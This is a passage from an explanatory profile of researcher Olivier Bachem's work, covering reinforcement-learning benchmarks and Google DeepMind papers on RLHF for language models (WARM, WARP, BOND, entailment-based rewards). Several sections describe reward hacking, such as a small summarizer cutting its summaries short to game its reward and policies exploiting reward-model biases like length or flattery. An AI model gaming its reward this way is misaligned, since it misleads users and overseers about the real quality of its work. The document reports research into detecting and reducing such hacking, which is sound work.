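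The main benchmark is a full match against a hand-written opponent at one of three difficulty levels. DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the reward each action will lead to, beat the easy opponent after 20 million steps. Beating the medium and hard opponents took 200 million steps with IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. At the quoted speed, one computer would need less than a day to simulate 20 million steps and eight days to simulate 200 million, so the easy level suits researchers with a single machine. Because the opponent's rules were fixed, these results do not show how the programs would fare against a team that adapts to them.

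Bachem was the guest on an August 2019 episode of the TWIML podcast. According to the episode page, *Disentangled Representations & Google Research Football with Olivier Bachem* (TWIML AI, 2019), he and the host spent much of the conversation on disentanglement before discussing how the football game differs from other training environments.

In 2020 he and his colleagues applied the approach of the 12,000-model study to reinforcement learning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al.) examined actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. An action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. Published descriptions of these methods often leave out small programming decisions that strongly affect the results, so it can be unclear whether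 a new algorithm is better or just better tuned.

The team built more than 50 such decisions into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including a walking humanoid. They varied related decisions together at random and judged each option mainly by its best runs, so that a good option would not look bad merely because it had been paired with poor ones.

One of the more surprising findings concerned the actor's behaviour before any training. Agents learned better if their first actions were small and hardly depended on what they observed. The authors recommend achieving this by making the initial weights in the actor's last layer 100 times smaller than usual. Their other main recommendations were:

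- Rescale the observations to a common range, and give the actor and the critic separate networks.
- Use the PPO algorithm, which limits how far one update can change the actor. A good starting point is to stop rewarding a change once an action's probability has shifted by about a quarter.
- Go through each batch of experience several times, and recalculate on every pass how much better each action was than predicted.
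- Tune the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, for each task, starting from 0.99.

All five tasks involve controlling a simulated body with fairly small networks, so the specific numbers may not carry over to other uses of reinforcement learning. Bachem was again the last author, and his co-authors included Gelly, from the disentanglement and football projects, and Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin, who later worked with him on language models.

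Bachem was also the last author on Brax (2021), a physics simulator. It runs on the same graphics chips or Google processors as the learning algorithm, so it can simulate thousands of robots in parallel.

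## Training language models from human feedback at Google DeepMind

From 2023, much of Bachem's work applied reinforcement learning to language models. The main difficulty was finding a reward that would not rise during training unless the model's output also improved.

### Rewarding summaries that match their source

Programs that summarize news articles often add details that the articles do not contain, partly because of their training data. XSum, a standard collection of about 200,000 BBC articles, treats each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the text to summarize. Because opening sentences often contain facts that the rest never repeats, a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add details. Earlier researchers had found that only 20% of these summaries follow from their articles.

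In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) took their reward from an existing entailment classifier, a network that estimates whether one text follows from another. Bachem was one of 19 authors. For each summary the policy wrote, the reward was

(1 − α) × ln(probability that the article entails the summary) + α × ln(probability under the starting model / probability under the policy)

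The first logarithm is −0.11 if the classifier's probability is 0.9, and −1.61 if it is 0.2. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and α sets its strength. The training works much like RLHF, except that nobody has to compare summaries by hand.

The table compares the team's largest models, which have 11 billion parameters each. The models summarized 100 articles, and three people rated each summary. α was 0.1 for the lighter penalty and 0.2 for the stronger one.

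| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stronger penalty | Lighter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Overlap with the BBC's summary (ROUGE-2) | 22.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

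The policy became more accurate partly by giving less detail. The team examined 60 summaries whose classifier label had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime behind an arrest. In 13, it had used a vaguer phrase, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida" in a summary about astronauts.

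Whether this made the summaries less informative depends on the measure. They overlapped less with the BBC's own summaries, but those are a poor standard because raters found only 23.6% of them fully supported. The raters also thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better. The two versions used different amounts of randomness when generating text as well as different penalties, so the penalty alone may not explain the gap between them.

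The classifier accepted many summaries that the raters rejected, and reinforcement learning cannot remove errors that the reward fails to detect. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, hacked the reward by shortening its summaries to half the length of the BBC's, since a summary that states very little is easy to support. Under the same settings, the larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length.

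### Averaging reward models

A reward model trained on preferences has more flaws to exploit than an entailment classifier, because it has to score every aspect of an answer at once. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried to make such models harder to exploit in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models). Bachem is sixth of the seven authors. In his slides on the project, Ramé describes himself as a student researcher supervised by Johan Ferret and a group called the RL5X team.

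A reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers, but the policy changes during training and starts to produce answers unlike any in that set. The reward model's scores for these answers can be both wrong and extreme, and a mistakenly high score trains the policy to produce more answers of the same kind.

The preferences are also unreliable. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. People who are tired or lack the expertise to judge an answer rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness, and the reward model learns those cues.

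A common remedy is an ensemble, which averages the scores that several reward models give each answer. An ensemble of six models takes six times the memory and computation of one. WARM averages the models' parameters instead. When two models are merged, a parameter that is 0.8 in one and 1.0 in the other becomes 0.9. The team still has to train all six models, but only the merged model has to score each answer when training the policy.

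Averaging the parameters of neural networks normally ruins them, because two networks trained from scratch can solve the same problem with quite different internal arrangements. It works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly close to it, so the merged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average. The reward models must also differ enough to make different mistakes, so the team varied the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. In some runs, the team also started the models from different points in the same earlier fine-tuning.

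The merged model should also be less sensitive to bad labels, and a simplified calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose five reward models each have one layer that detects features of an answer and another that turns those features into a score. All five learn a sound feature, such as accuracy, but only one picks up a quirk from mislabelled examples.

- In an ensemble, the quirk adds 1 to one model's score and 0 to the other four, so its average weight is 1/5, or 0.2.
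- In the merged model, the quirk has a strength of 0.2 in the detecting layer and 0.2 in the scoring layer. Its weight is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Accuracy keeps a weight of 1 in both cases. The team tested the idea on real networks by reversing 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than the ensemble did, and was slightly more accurate on an unfamiliar kind of summary.

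The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. A large Google language model, PaLM-L, chose between pairs of summaries in place of human labellers, and small reward models were trained on its choices. To detect hacking, the team scored the policy throughout training with a separate, larger reward model that was not used to train it. The score from this model rose at first, then collapsed, and the reward used in training did not reliably indicate the collapse. With WARM, the score peaked higher and collapsed later. Merging ten models delayed the collapse further than merging six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were individually less accurate.

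PaLM-L also compared the finished summaries. Those from the best WARM policy beat the starting model's 99.8% of the time and beat those from a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Without reinforcement learning, the summary that WARM scored highest among many candidates beat a randomly picked one up to 92.5% of the time.

These win rates are good evidence that WARM captures PaLM-L's preferences more accurately than a single reward model does. They are weaker evidence about human preferences, because PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the results. If PaLM-L is biased toward a certain style, a policy that writes in that style will win more often.

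The method's main limit is that it cannot remove a bias that all the reward models share. In the simplified calculation, if all five models reward length, length has a strength of 1 in both layers, and 1 × 1 is still 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this and give the same example. An ensemble would not remove the bias either, but unlike this method, it can combine networks with different designs and pretraining, and wide disagreement between their scores can serve as a warning.

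Correcting a known bias directly may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites WARM, is subtitled "Single-Axis Bias Mitigations Redirect Optimization Pressure". That is, if developers stop rewarding length, the policy may exploit another flaw in the reward model, such as a tendency to reward flattery. Other researchers have returned to the problem of the changing policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to correct for the gap between the answers a reward model learned from and those the policy now writes.

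### Improving the policy

Three other papers leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns. Bachem is the last author on all three.

*WARP*, by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), applies weight averaging to policies. The usual penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, which limits reward hacking but also limits how much the policy can improve. WARP gradually relaxes this constraint by moving the penalty's reference point 1% of the way towards the current policy after each training step.

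The team trains two or more policies separately in this way and merges them. The policies' changes from the starting model are almost at right angles to each other, so a plain average of two changes of length 1 would have a length of about 0.71. WARP uses a spherical average, which keeps the length at 1. It then moves the merged policy back towards the starting model, keeping 30% of the change, and uses the result as the starting point for another round.

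After three rounds of WARP, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 66.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 1.1 of the same size. This comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. Side-by-side tests against Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, come closer. In these tests, a win added 0.5 to 1.5 points depending on its margin, and a loss subtracted points on the same scale. A single policy with the moving reference point averaged 0.07. One round of WARP raised the average to 0.13 and three rounds raised it to 0.18, after which it stopped improving. Each round takes a lot of compute because it needs at least two full reinforcement-learning runs.

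A program can answer a question well by writing N answers, scoring them all and showing only the best, but this takes N times as much computation as writing one. *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), uses distillation to train a policy that writes answers like the best of N at the first attempt.

The target is a known formula. When exact repeats are rare, picking the best of N multiplies the probability of an answer by about

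N × (share of the starting model's answers that are no better)^(N − 1)

With N = 4, an answer better than 95% of the others becomes 3.4 times as likely, one better than 50% becomes half as likely, and one better than only 10% becomes 1/250 as likely. The formula mainly suppresses bad answers. It also depends only on how answers rank, so the margin by which one answer outscores another has no effect. The team conjectures that both properties make reward hacking harder.

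A large N would make training slow, so the practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy to imitate the better of two answers. Each round doubles the effective N, so two rounds correspond to the best of four and ten to the best of 1,024. For each question, the current policy generates one answer and a slowly updated copy of it generates two. Training makes the better of the copy's two answers more likely and penalizes the policy's answer if it is worse than both.

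The penalty is ln 16, or about 2.77. A middling answer loses to both others a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69. This matches the exact theory, in which such an answer gets a reward of ln 0.5, or −0.69.

On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at any given distance from the starting model than a standard algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. The same reward model guided the training and scored the answers, so this result shows more efficient optimization but not, by itself, that people would prefer the answers.

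The earlier *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses distillation in its more familiar form, with a small "student" model learning from a large "teacher". Students usually learn from finished texts, written by people or by the teacher. When a student later writes on its own, an early mistake can lead to situations that its training never covered, where it makes further mistakes. In this paper, the student wrote the training texts instead, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for the next word at every point.

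Suppose a student model writes "12 × 3 = 35, so the total is". The teacher model's probabilities after the equals sign strongly favour 36, and training shifts the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher also supplies probabilities for every word after the mistake, so the student is also trained to continue from its own errors. This feedback is more detailed than in reinforcement learning, where a whole answer usually receives a single score.

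The team tested students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. For example, if standard distillation added two points in summarization, the new method would add about four. The method requires a student that can already write passably, since the teacher's corrections are of little use on incoherent text.

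Two papers from 2026 build on the method and study where it fails. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* examines where it helps or hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* examines how the student's learning progresses.

### Released models and credits

According to Sessa and colleagues, Google used J-BOND to fine-tune both sizes of Gemma 1.1, both sizes of RecurrentGemma (which has a different internal design) and CodeGemma 1.1 (a version for programming). J-BOND's slowly updated copy of the model works like WARP's moving reference point, so that part of WARP probably reached users too. The WARP experiments produced a research model, which the team compared with the released models.

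Nino Vieillard co-wrote all five papers, and Ferret, Robert Dadashi and Léonard Hussenot co-wrote all but the one about on-policy distillation. That paper is the only one to list individual roles beyond equal first authorship. It credits Piotr Stanczyk and Sabela Ramos with infrastructure and lists no special role for Bachem.

The model reports reveal a little more. The dblp bibliography lists him on three before Gemma 4:

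- **RecurrentGemma (2024):** He is 14th, directly after Dadashi, Hussenot, Ferret and Sertan Girgin.
- **Gemma 2 (2024):** He is 28th. The names after his run alphabetically by first name, starting with Alanna Walton, so he was probably the last of a group of main contributors.
- **MedGemma (2025):** He is 61st of 81 on the report for this medical version of Gemma, among other members of the Gemma team.

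No Gemini report appears on Bachem's dblp page. This is weak evidence that he had no part in Gemini, because dblp seems to cut off very long author lists. Its author list for Gemma 2 ends at first names beginning with L.

His colleagues' roles in Gemini are easier to establish. Dadashi writes that he built the RLHF part of the first version of Bard, the chatbot that became the Gemini app, in late 2022 and early 2023. In 2025 he led post-training for Gemini Nano v3, a small model that runs on Google's Pixel 10 phone. Hussenot writes that he contributed to post-training for many versions of Bard and Gemini, but neither he nor Dadashi mentions Bachem.

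### Public statements on alignment

Bachem does not appear to have set out his own views on AI alignment, risk or governance in a talk, interview or published essay. His 2019 podcast interview was on other subjects.

Three of the papers Bachem co-wrote discuss safety. The WARM paper warns that reward hacking can become a safety risk as language models take on important decisions, and it presents its method as only one part of responsible development. The WARP paper calls for repeated safety assessments if developers improve models through successive rounds of merging. The BOND paper ends with the hope that its method will make AI systems safer and more reliable. These papers have seven, ten and twenty authors, so the passages are poor evidence of what Bachem thinks about the risks of AI or how governments should respond to them.
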